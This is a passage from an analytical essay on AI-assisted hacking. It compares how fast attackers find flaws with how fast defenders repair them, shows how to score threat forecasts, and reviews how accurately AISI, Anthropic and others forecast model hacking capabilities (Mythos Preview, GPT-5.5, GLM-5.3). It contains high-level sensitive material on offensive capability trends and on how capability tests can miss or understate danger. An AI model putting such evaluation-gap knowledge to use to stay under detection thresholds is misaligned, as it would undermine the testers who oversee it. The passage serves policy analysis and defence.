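|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| New model, repairs no faster | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| New model, repairs three times as fast | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| New model, repairs six times as fast | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |

An offensive unit would report that the new model had tripled the attackers' speed, whether the hospitals ended up with 90 open flaws or 15. The hospitals' exposure falls only if their repairs speed up by more than the attackers' search does.

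The defenders' workload matters as well. If each repair takes 20 hours, the hospitals' monthly repair work rises from 200 hours to 600. If they can pay for only 400 hours, they will repair 20 flaws a month while attackers find 30, and after a year they will have 120 more unrepaired flaws.

Defenders can also use the new model. If the hospitals' software suppliers find and fix 20 of the 30 flaws before the attackers find them, the attackers are back to finding ten a month. With repairs taking one month, ten flaws are then open, a third of the original number. The model has made the hospitals safer, although its score on the attack test is the same.

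The calculation treats all flaws as equal, and an attacker may need only one. Suppose each open flaw has a 5 percent chance of letting an attacker in during a given month. With 30 open flaws, the chance of at least one break-in that month is 79 percent, and with 15 it is 54 percent. Halving the number of flaws therefore does not halve that chance. The hospitals would also need ways to limit the damage once an attacker is inside.

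### Who is gaining in 2026

Software makers are finding and fixing more flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports a November speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Officials had still not seen a matching rise in attacks.

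A record month of security patches helps defenders only if they install them. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that have a patch the victim did not install in time. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. The same patches may therefore protect a bank that installs them in two days and endanger a hospital that takes three months.

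Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin reports that the argument starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's agent can easily tell whether an attack worked and can usually try again if it failed. A defender's agent often has no clear sign of success, and it works on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

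If Chismon is right, AI will speed up the search for flaws much more than it speeds up repairs. Suppose the hospitals take three months to fix a flaw, with half a month spent writing the repair and the rest spent testing, approving and installing it. An AI model that writes repairs instantly would cut the total only to two and a half months. If attackers find 30 flaws a month, 75 would be open at any time instead of 90, still far more than the 30 that were open originally.

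Six weeks after Chismon's article, the NCSC's annual report predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network, can watch it and can change it, but added that this advantage "is not a given". The two positions are compatible, since Chismon was describing what defenders can safely automate today and the report was describing what they could achieve with investment and effort. But an official who read only one of them could misjudge who is ahead.

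The British government is now paying for more defence. Project DROMOS, a trial of AI on the government's own networks, was meant to last four weeks but grew, and it found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The government plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will look for weaknesses across the country's infrastructure and £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. Blocking attacks would help while repairs are pending, but finding more weaknesses will help only if the owners can repair them. Horne blames the present situation on decades of "doing tech on the cheap". The government also plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, which might speed up repairs more than another search for flaws would.

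Neither Chismon nor Horne expects AI to give attackers new aims or completely new methods. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will mainly increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Those are the attackers' rates in the calculation, and they need comparing with the defenders'.

### Testing against a defence that responds

The same problem affects the ranges on which units test models. On a range without active defenders, nobody stops a model whose actions are easy to detect. In the invented hospital case, the model reached the patient records in 45 percent of runs without defenders. If the attack took ten steps and security staff had a 10 percent chance of noticing and stopping it at each one, the model would get through all ten only 35 percent of the time. Its overall success rate would then fall to about 16 percent.

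The true figure could be higher, because a model that knew people were watching might work more quietly. It might also finish before anyone could respond. If staff need four hours to react to an alarm, they can stop an attack that lasts a day but not one that lasts an hour. A unit could measure this by putting a real security team on the range and timing both sides, though this costs more and the team would have to behave as it does on an ordinary night.

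Eligible Receiver 97 included live defenders, so it exposed failures in their response that an attack on an unguarded copy of the network would not have revealed. In that respect, it was closer to a net assessment than most tests of AI models are.

### An office for AI

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes some of the parts of a net-assessment office for AI. In its scenario, the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. A "geopolitics division" would track rival countries' progress and prepare for crises, such as the theft of a model. A separate team, with no role in managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development.

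That independence would help counter the incentives to exaggerate or play down a threat. But the division would mostly compare the United States with other countries that build AI, while a hospital needs to know whether criminals are improving faster than its own defences. The plan also depends on a government project that does not exist, and private companies build the leading American models.

An office that compared attackers with defenders would need information that is now scattered.

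| What the office would need to know | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|
| What the newest models can do in an attack | Developers and government testers |
| How quickly suppliers repair flaws | Software makers |
| How quickly organisations install the repairs | The organisations and their security contractors |
| What attackers are doing with AI | Intelligence agencies and investigators of break-ins |
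| What attacks and defences cost | Victims, insurers and security companies |

Bracken describes what can happen when this kind of information is kept separate. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND overestimated the threat from Soviet bombers because they did not know that many of the planes had unreliable engines and would have failed over the Arctic. A few intelligence officials knew but could not say so, and the Pentagon's readers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

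The American government once tried to prevent this through a joint committee. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* records President Nixon's decision to set up a standing committee for net assessment, with members from the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA and a chair from the White House's national security staff. A similar committee for AI would also need a way to get information from companies, which hold most of it and may fear that regulators, customers or rivals will see it.

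The NCSC may be the existing body best placed to judge both sides. It belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it can learn about attackers, and its new projects should provide better information about defences. AISI could supply the results of model tests. But the NCSC is responsible for improving the country's defences, so it would be assessing its own work. Marshall's office had no weapons programme to protect and reported directly to the defense secretary, which made it easier to give an unwelcome answer.

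Supporters of offensive units can fairly object that Marshall studied changes over decades, whereas open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in months. An assessment that took a year to write would describe models that attackers had already replaced. But defenders change much more slowly. A hospital's old equipment, small staff and cautious approval process will probably be much the same next year, so an office could study them in depth and update the figures for attackers whenever a stronger model appears. The office would need an offensive unit to supply those figures before the model's release.

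## How to score a warning

An office that compared attackers with defenders would depend on an offensive unit's forecasts, so it would need to know how far to trust them. People disagree about how reliable the forecasts are partly because they measure success differently. Supporters of offensive units count the dangers a unit noticed before anyone else, and critics count the warnings of attacks that never came. Sceptics ask whether anybody acted on a warning, and advocates of net assessment ask whether the defenders had time to respond. A unit can do well by one standard and badly by another in the same year.

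### Ten invented forecasts

Suppose that on 1 January a unit forecasts whether criminals will use a new AI-assisted attack against each of ten kinds of organisation by the end of the year. It forecasts an 80 percent chance of an attack for five kinds and a 20 percent chance for the other five. It also predicts a date for each of the five likelier attacks.

| Target | Chance given | Date expected | Date attacked | Lead time | Time needed to prepare |
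|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 80% | 1 September | 1 April | 3 months | 6 months |
| Banks | 80% | 1 June | 1 July | 6 months | 1 month |
| Water companies | 80% | 1 October | 1 June | 5 months | 9 months |
| Schools | 80% | 1 September | 1 March | 2 months | 4 months |
| Airports | 80% | 1 November | No attack | – | 3 months |
| Law firms | 20% | None given | 1 October | 9 months | 2 months |
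| Courts, farms, railways and universities | 20% each | None given | No attack | – | 2 months |

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Here the unit was on the right side of 50 percent eight times, scoring 0.04 each time, and on the wrong side twice (airports and law firms), scoring 0.64 each time, for an average of 0.16.

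Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events occur. The unit was perfectly calibrated, because criminals attacked four of the five targets it gave an 80 percent chance of attack and one of the five it gave 20 percent. But a forecaster who gave all ten targets 50 percent would also have been perfectly calibrated, since criminals attacked five of them, and nobody could have used those forecasts to choose which organisations to protect. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't.

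The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. It is the share that happened times the share that did not, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, where a group is all the forecasts that gave the same probability. The groups' frequencies are 80 and 20 percent and the overall frequency is 50 percent, so both gaps are 0.3 and discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its frequency, here zero. The score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. The lazy forecaster has zero discrimination and scores 0.25.

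An official usually has to decide whether to act, so it also helps to count warnings. If a forecast above 50 percent counts as a warning, the unit warned of four out of five attacks, which is its hit rate. It also warned in one out of five quiet cases, which is its false-alarm rate. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of warnings that turn out false, but the two can be very different when attacks are rare. In the invented Pearl Harbor calculation, the warning sign had a false-alarm rate of only 5 percent, yet about 93 percent of the alarms were false.

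A unit can get a perfect hit rate by warning about everything, so neither rate means much alone. One way to combine them is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the unit gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen attack that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and the unit gets 0.8.

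The unit looks much worse on dates. Its forecasts for the four attacks it warned of were off by four months on average, and three of the attacks came earlier than forecast. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a test, used by another research team, that allows an error of up to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. The unit expected the hospital attack in eight months, so the test allowed an error of 2.4 months, but the unit was off by five. Only the forecast for banks passes. The direction of the error matters more to a defender than its size, because a defender whose attack comes late has only spent money on being ready too soon.

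Banks were also the only target the unit warned about early enough. So although the unit was perfectly calibrated and had a hit rate of 80 percent, it gave adequate warning of only one attack in five.

Ten forecasts are also too few to establish skill. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least eight right in about one of every 18 sets of ten. That figure assumes the events are independent, but one new open-weight model could set off several of the attacks at once.

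### When acting is worthwhile

Acting can be worthwhile for an official even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose protection costs C whether or not the attack comes, and avoids a loss of L if the attack comes. If the probability of attack is p, protection avoids an average loss of p × L. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

If each kind of organisation in the example can spend £4 million to avoid a £10 million loss, it should act when the chance of attack is above 40 percent.

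| Who pays for protection | Spending | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £50 million | £50 million |
| All ten | £40 million | £0 | £40 million |
| The five with an 80 percent forecast | £20 million | £10 million | £30 million |
| The same five, if late protection is useless | £20 million | £40 million | £60 million |

If protection is in place in time, the unit's forecasts save £10 million compared with protecting everyone. If protection cost £1 million, the threshold would be 10 percent and all ten should buy it, including those with a forecast of 20 percent. If it cost £9 million, the threshold would be 90 percent and none should buy it. In both cases the forecasts would be as accurate as before but wouldn't change anyone's decision.

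The blame-averse unit followed this same rule when it warned at 1 in 11. A false alarm wastes C, while a missed attack causes a net loss of L − C, because C was not spent. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, L − C is 10C, so L is 11C.

In the table's last row, hospitals, water companies and schools pay for protection that arrives too late, so following a perfectly calibrated unit costs £10 million more than ignoring it. The rule still works if L means the loss that acting can still avoid. An official with only a one in four chance of finishing in time should count the £10 million loss as £2.5 million, which would not justify spending £4 million even if the attack were certain. This calculation harshly assumes that defences not finished in time are worth nothing, when half-finished defences may help and finished ones also protect against later attacks. The rule also treats all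 losses as money, and a hospital might reasonably pay more than the rule allows to avoid a disaster it could not recover from.

### What scoring has found elsewhere

Intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts. One exception was a Canadian government division that assessed the Middle East and Africa. From 2005 to 2011, its 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) had experts from outside the division check what happened, and scored 1,514 of the forecasts.

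The analysts did very well. Their Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and the area under their ROC curve was 0.94. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

The analysts' main fault was caution. Their forecasts were too close to 50 percent, for both likely and unlikely events. Moving each forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, for example from 75 to 90 percent, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The analysts were most cautious about difficult and important subjects. But across all the events, their average forecast was within a percentage point of the true frequency, so they didn't generally predict more events than occurred. This is some evidence against the idea that professional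 assessors always exaggerate, although many of the events were not threats.

An AI unit should not expect to do as well as the Canadian analysts. Some of their forecasts were fairly safe, such as one that neither of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Many of the analysts had also studied their region for years, and they seldom forecast more than about a year ahead.

Kott and Perconti, two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied much longer-range forecasts: 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a fully tested system, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged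 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection, which is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters.

The result depends heavily on the scoring method, though. In the study that allowed a 30 percent error in dates, only 14 percent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology had arrived by 2020, so one that came ten years early counted as a success. By that standard, the American forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb by 1953 were right, although the bomb came earlier. Albert Wohlstetter's count of missile forecasts did record the direction of their errors.

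Kott and Perconti also scored hedged forecasts as if they were unhedged. If an author had written that a technology might be available given enough progress, they scored the claim that it would be available. This makes it impossible to measure calibration. They did not count important technologies that nobody forecast, though they call such misses as serious as wrong forecasts, so their 0.76 is not a hit rate.

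The American intelligence forecasting tournaments tested whether keeping score can improve forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that began in 2011, in which five research programmes answered more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. An agency that funds intelligence research paid for the contest and ranked the programmes by Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, which used volunteers, won. Its best method beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60 percent, and beat the other programmes by 40 percent. Training people in probability and putting them in teams each improved accuracy by about 10 percent, and better ways of combining the forecasts added another 35 percent.

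*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that individual skill was surprisingly consistent across more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. An offensive unit that scored its members' forecasts could learn which members to listen to.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the forecasting consultants technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), concludes that nobody had directly compared the project's best volunteers, the "superforecasters", with intelligence analysts who had access to secrets. People often repeat that the superforecasters beat the analysts by 30 percent, but the study behind that claim compared the project's best way of combining forecasts, which the researchers picked afterwards, with a prediction market for analysts. Participants in a prediction market trade shares that pay out if an event happens,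 and the price serves as a probability. When the volunteers also used a market, the two groups did about equally well.

The history of the analysts' market suggests that a good score is not enough to get a forecast used. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market gathered about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and that these were more accurate than traditional reports. Yet one official estimated that finished reports had cited it only 10 to 20 times before its funding ran out in 2020. Of the 25 national security professionals interviewed for the paper about such tools, 60 percent mentioned bureaucratic politics as an obstacle and 56 percent mentioned a lack of interest in probabilities.

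### How capability tests give late warning

An offensive unit bases its forecasts on its tests, which can miss a danger that already exists. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how this happens.

They put danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and suppose that a government wants to know when an AI model passes 5. Different tests detect different levels of danger. The unit's estimate is the highest level at which any test gives a positive result, so it is a minimum, and the true level may be higher.

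How much higher depends on the tests' sensitivity, roughly how densely effective tests cover each part of the scale. If sensitivity is a constant k and the AI model is a distance d past the threshold, the chance that every relevant test misses this is e^(−k × d), where e is about 2.718. If sensitivity varies along the scale, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level replaces k × d.

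With a sensitivity of 0.5, the tests have a 61 percent chance of missing a model one point past the threshold, and a 37 percent chance when it is two points past. With a sensitivity of 2, the chances fall to 14 and 2 percent.

In the model, tests can fail in two ways. They can lead the unit to underestimate how dangerous AI is, by an average that settles at 1 ÷ k, which is two points with the weaker tests and half a point with the stronger ones. They can also detect the crossing late. If AI gains one point of danger per step of progress, the stronger tests detect the crossing half a step late on average, and the weaker ones 1.5 steps late. About 8 percent of the time, the weaker tests still haven't detected it by the end of the scale.

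Late detection matters because it uses up lead time. If a step of progress takes four months, a delay of 1.5 steps lasts six months, which is as long as the hypothetical hospitals need to make their repairs.

Bova and colleagues then vary where the unit puts its effort. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody paid for harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40 percent for the weaker tests and 10 percent for the stronger ones. If the unit instead tests thoroughly only above level 6, it sees almost no rise in danger until the threshold has been crossed. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests just above the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. Google uses similar logic for its alert thresholds.

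Competition can make good early results misleading. In one simulation, developers pay for plenty of tests at first and then cut back as the commercial rewards grow. The early estimates are accurate, so people come to trust them, but later estimates fall badly behind just after AI crosses the threshold.

The model leaves out false positives, so a unit in it can err only by underestimating danger, and the model can't help settle whether real units exaggerate. It also puts all dangers on one scale, although an AI system may be good at hacking and poor at biology. Bova and colleagues did not estimate the sensitivity of any real tests, which they think would be difficult, so they show how testing could fail but not how often it does.

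### When the warning prevents the attack

A warning that leads people to prevent an attack can look like a false alarm, so a unit that cared only about its score would prefer to be ignored. Suppose a unit correctly estimates an 80 percent chance of an attack on hospitals. If the hospitals ignore the warning, the unit's expected Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). If they make repairs that cut the chance to 10 percent, its expected score is 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 percent.

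The simplest remedy is to give two probabilities, for example 80 percent if the hospitals do nothing and 10 percent if they finish the repairs by June. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored, but a unit that issues many warnings will build up a record for both kinds of forecast. Comparing the two records may still mislead, because officials are more likely to act on the warnings that look most serious.

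Repairs that reach some places first offer better evidence. Suppose 100 hospitals have made the repairs and 100 have not when the attacks begin, and criminals break into two of the repaired hospitals and 12 of the others. This suggests that the danger was real and the repairs worked. However, the hospitals that finished first may be better run, and criminals who fail at one hospital may move on to an unrepaired one. Either would make the repairs look more effective than they are. If an official cannot repair every hospital at once, choosing the order at random would deal with the first problem but not the second.

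Investigators can also look for failed attempts. If a hospital's records show that criminals tried to use a flaw after the hospital repaired it, the unit deserves credit for the warning. Such records would help explain why software makers issued so many repairs in 2026 without a matching rise in attacks. If nobody tried, the unit should not get credit just because it says criminals must have given up.

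Ikani argues that a warning's success is a matter of degree, and that scoring warnings only as right or wrong overlooks those that reduced the harm or improved preparations without preventing the crisis.

### Vague, secret and rare events

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent. They also note that when a predicted event fails to occur, forecasters often say it will happen eventually, which cannot be disproved if the forecast has no end date.

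Scorers cannot fully make up for vague wording afterwards. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely. Giving those forecasts partial outcomes would have worsened the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes could use only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts made in words such as "likely". Those they could use were again accurate but too cautious.

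Another approach is to ask readers what probability a report implies. An American study did this with five analysts. One criticism of the results is that the readers' Brier scores for the same kind of reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and closely followed the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the exercise may have measured the readers as much as the reports.

Outsiders cannot score a secret forecast, but people with access to it may still be able to. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser say that American intelligence agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates, and reject the claim that doing so would be impossible or unwise. The Canadian study shows that researchers can publish scores without revealing sensitive forecasts. A unit could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each secret forecast and reveal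 the text later, as Anthropic did with its reports on software flaws. But a dishonest unit could publish fingerprints of ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, a unit should number all its forecasts and commit to a date for revealing each one, or let an inspector with security clearance read them.

The Brier score is a poor measure of how well a unit forecasts rare events. Suppose that criminals attack one of 100 targets. A forecaster who gives every target a zero chance scores 0.010, close to the perfect score of zero. A unit that gives 20 percent to five targets, including the right one, and zero to the rest scores 0.008. That is only slightly better, although the unit has narrowed the search from 100 targets to five. Hit and false-alarm rates show its value better, but with a single attack the hit rate can only be zero or 100 percent. It may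 be decades before there are enough catastrophic attacks to score. Until then, a unit can forecast more frequent events that should come earlier, such as criminals first using AI for one step of an attack. Success with these is only indirect evidence that it can forecast a catastrophe.

AI units also have to deal with tests going out of date. A unit might forecast in January that some model will pass 60 percent of a test by December, then replace the test in October because models find it too easy. Cancelling the forecast would bias the record, since people replace tests when progress is fast, and a disproportionate share of the cancelled forecasts would be forecasts of fast progress. The unit should keep the old test and run it on new models until the forecast expires. If it can't, it should run both tests on the same models for a while, so that it can convert one score into the other using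 a method it has already published.

### A record that outsiders could score

A unit needs to write down its forecasts before the results are known, in enough detail that someone outside the unit could score them without asking the unit to explain them.

| What the unit should record | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|
| The exact event, the end date and who will decide whether it happened | Whether the forecast came true |
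| The probability, with the date of every change | Brier score, calibration and discrimination |
| The most likely date, with a range | Error in dates, and its direction |
| Who received the warning and when, and how long they need to prepare | Whether the lead time was enough |
| The recipient's estimate of the cost of acting and the loss it would avoid | Whether acting was worthwhile |
| Separate probabilities with and without action, and what the recipient did | Whether the warning prevented the attack |
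| The version of each test, the tools, the computing budget and the number of runs | Whether a weak test caused the error |
| Every forecast, including those it withdrew or could not resolve | Whether it hid its failures |

Bova and colleagues suggest that testers also state beforehand what results they would expect if their current estimate of the danger is right, and what they would expect if it is too low. This would make it harder for the unit to explain away a surprising result when a release is close.

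Scorers should compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that next year will bring as many attacks as this year. A unit that can't beat the baseline adds little, however good its score looks. Outsiders also need to keep a list of important attacks the unit never forecast, because the unit's record of its own forecasts can't include them.

The unit should decide in advance how it will average its scores. Technicalities and colleagues note that the tournament's method rewarded inflated probabilities on questions of the form "Will this happen by December?" It averaged the daily scores over the time a question stayed open. If the event occurred, the question closed early, so the average covered fewer days and each forecast counted for more. In an extreme hypothetical case, a question is scheduled to stay open for ten days but the event can happen only on the first.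 A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent would get the best expected score by saying 53 percent on that day. Scoring each forecast separately and weighting them all equally removes the incentive to inflate probabilities.

A unit could still improve its score by choosing easy questions. An outside body could set some of the questions, as the intelligence agencies did for the tournament. Staff may also resist keeping a record at all. Samotin and colleagues mention that many intelligence analysts reportedly worry that managers will give too much weight to probability estimates in performance reviews. Publishing scores only for the whole unit, and using individual scores only for training, might make staff more willing to give probability estimates.

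## How well the units have forecast AI capabilities

No AI unit appears to have published a record of forecasts that outsiders could score. The units' predictions are scattered across blog posts, interviews and ministers' remarks, and hardly any came with a probability or an exact definition of the event. Dates are easier to check, but nearly all the dated evidence is about hacking. The best-known hacking forecasts of 2025 and 2026 were too late, because models could do things sooner than their testers had expected.

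### AISI's doubling times

AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the model takes. It uses a fixed collection of tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model on the collection and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period to estimate how long the task length takes to double.

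In November 2025 AISI estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also calculates a doubling time for software tasks from the results of METR, the independent evaluator. The three rates imply very different amounts of growth over a year.

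| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to get from one-hour tasks to 12-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 29 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 17 months |
| 4.2 months (METR's software tasks) | 7.2 times | 15 months |

The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours. An official using the November figure would have expected models to need a year longer to complete a task of that length than an official using the February figure.

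Two months later both figures looked too slow. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026 and were well above both curves. AISI can't reliably measure how far above, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt.

As a rough measure of the error, models starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have needed 39 months to reach eight-hour tasks at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate, but they took only seven or eight months. The true error was probably smaller, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking at the time and six tasks are a very small sample.

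AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare new models with old ones on equal terms. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. In its larger simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would do better still with more. Newer models gain most from a higher limit, so the 2.5 million cap probably leads AISI to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

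As a planning assumption, the curve was too slow twice in about six months. It would be unfair to call it a failed prediction, since AISI says that it "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare, and an official deciding how fast to repair the hospitals will use it as a forecast because there is little else to use. The curve also rests on only a few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

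### How soon rivals would match Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The next day, Axios (2026) reported that Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, estimated that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

The same newsletter reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of the month, and AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, and did better than Mythos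 Preview on a set of shorter hacking puzzles. If these results count as matching Mythos Preview, even the lower end of Graham's estimate was about five months too late.

Whether it counts depends on which version of Mythos Preview one means. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that testers had used two, an early one saved during development and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. GPT-5.5 was close to the early version. In AISI's tests, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5 by then. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten, which no other model had done. With ten attempts each, a gap of three can easily be luck, so these runs alone would not settle the question.

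Epoch AI has better evidence, because it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build a working attack from a flaw. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

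Graham's estimate fits these figures better. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a rival that kept up with the trend would match it in about November, which is inside the window. In that case, anyone could have made roughly the same estimate by extending the trend line.

*How good is Mythos?* disputes that there was a jump. On CyberGym, a test in which models must crash a program using a description of a known flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, and both the score and the date fit the earlier trend almost exactly. The article treats CyberGym as a test on which scores can still rise, but Epoch AI suspects that they hardly can, because some of the flaws are described too vaguely for any model to get right. If so, a much better model would score only slightly higher, and the CyberGym results can't rule out a large jump in the ability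 to build attacks.

Rivals may, however, have been close behind in finding flaws when Graham spoke. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked internet tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and their lead saw no sign that it beat earlier tools. The estimate covered "similar" powers without separating the two skills, so nobody can give it a single score.

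### How soon open-weight models would follow

An open-weight model is more dangerous to a hospital than a similarly capable, guarded model at OpenAI. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on separate hacking tasks, but only like Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the ranges. A model may be able to do each step of an attack but still fail at a long one, so the seven-month gap is arguably the better guide to complete attacks. However, AISI has fewer ranges than tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence.

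CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, agreed about the shorter gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, though its overall ability was closer to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025.

AISI warned that its measurement did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made it possible to check. Counting from 7 April, a gap of four to seven months would end between early August and early November 2026, and the older gap of six to ten months would end between October 2026 and February 2027. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the model's parameters for two weeks of safety work, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano,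 Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

By Anthropic's own judgement, AISI's recent gap gave the right date, while Anthropic's estimates were too late. GLM-5.3 came out before October, when Graham's window opened. The six-to-12-month forecast that Anthropic's team made in May implied November at the earliest.

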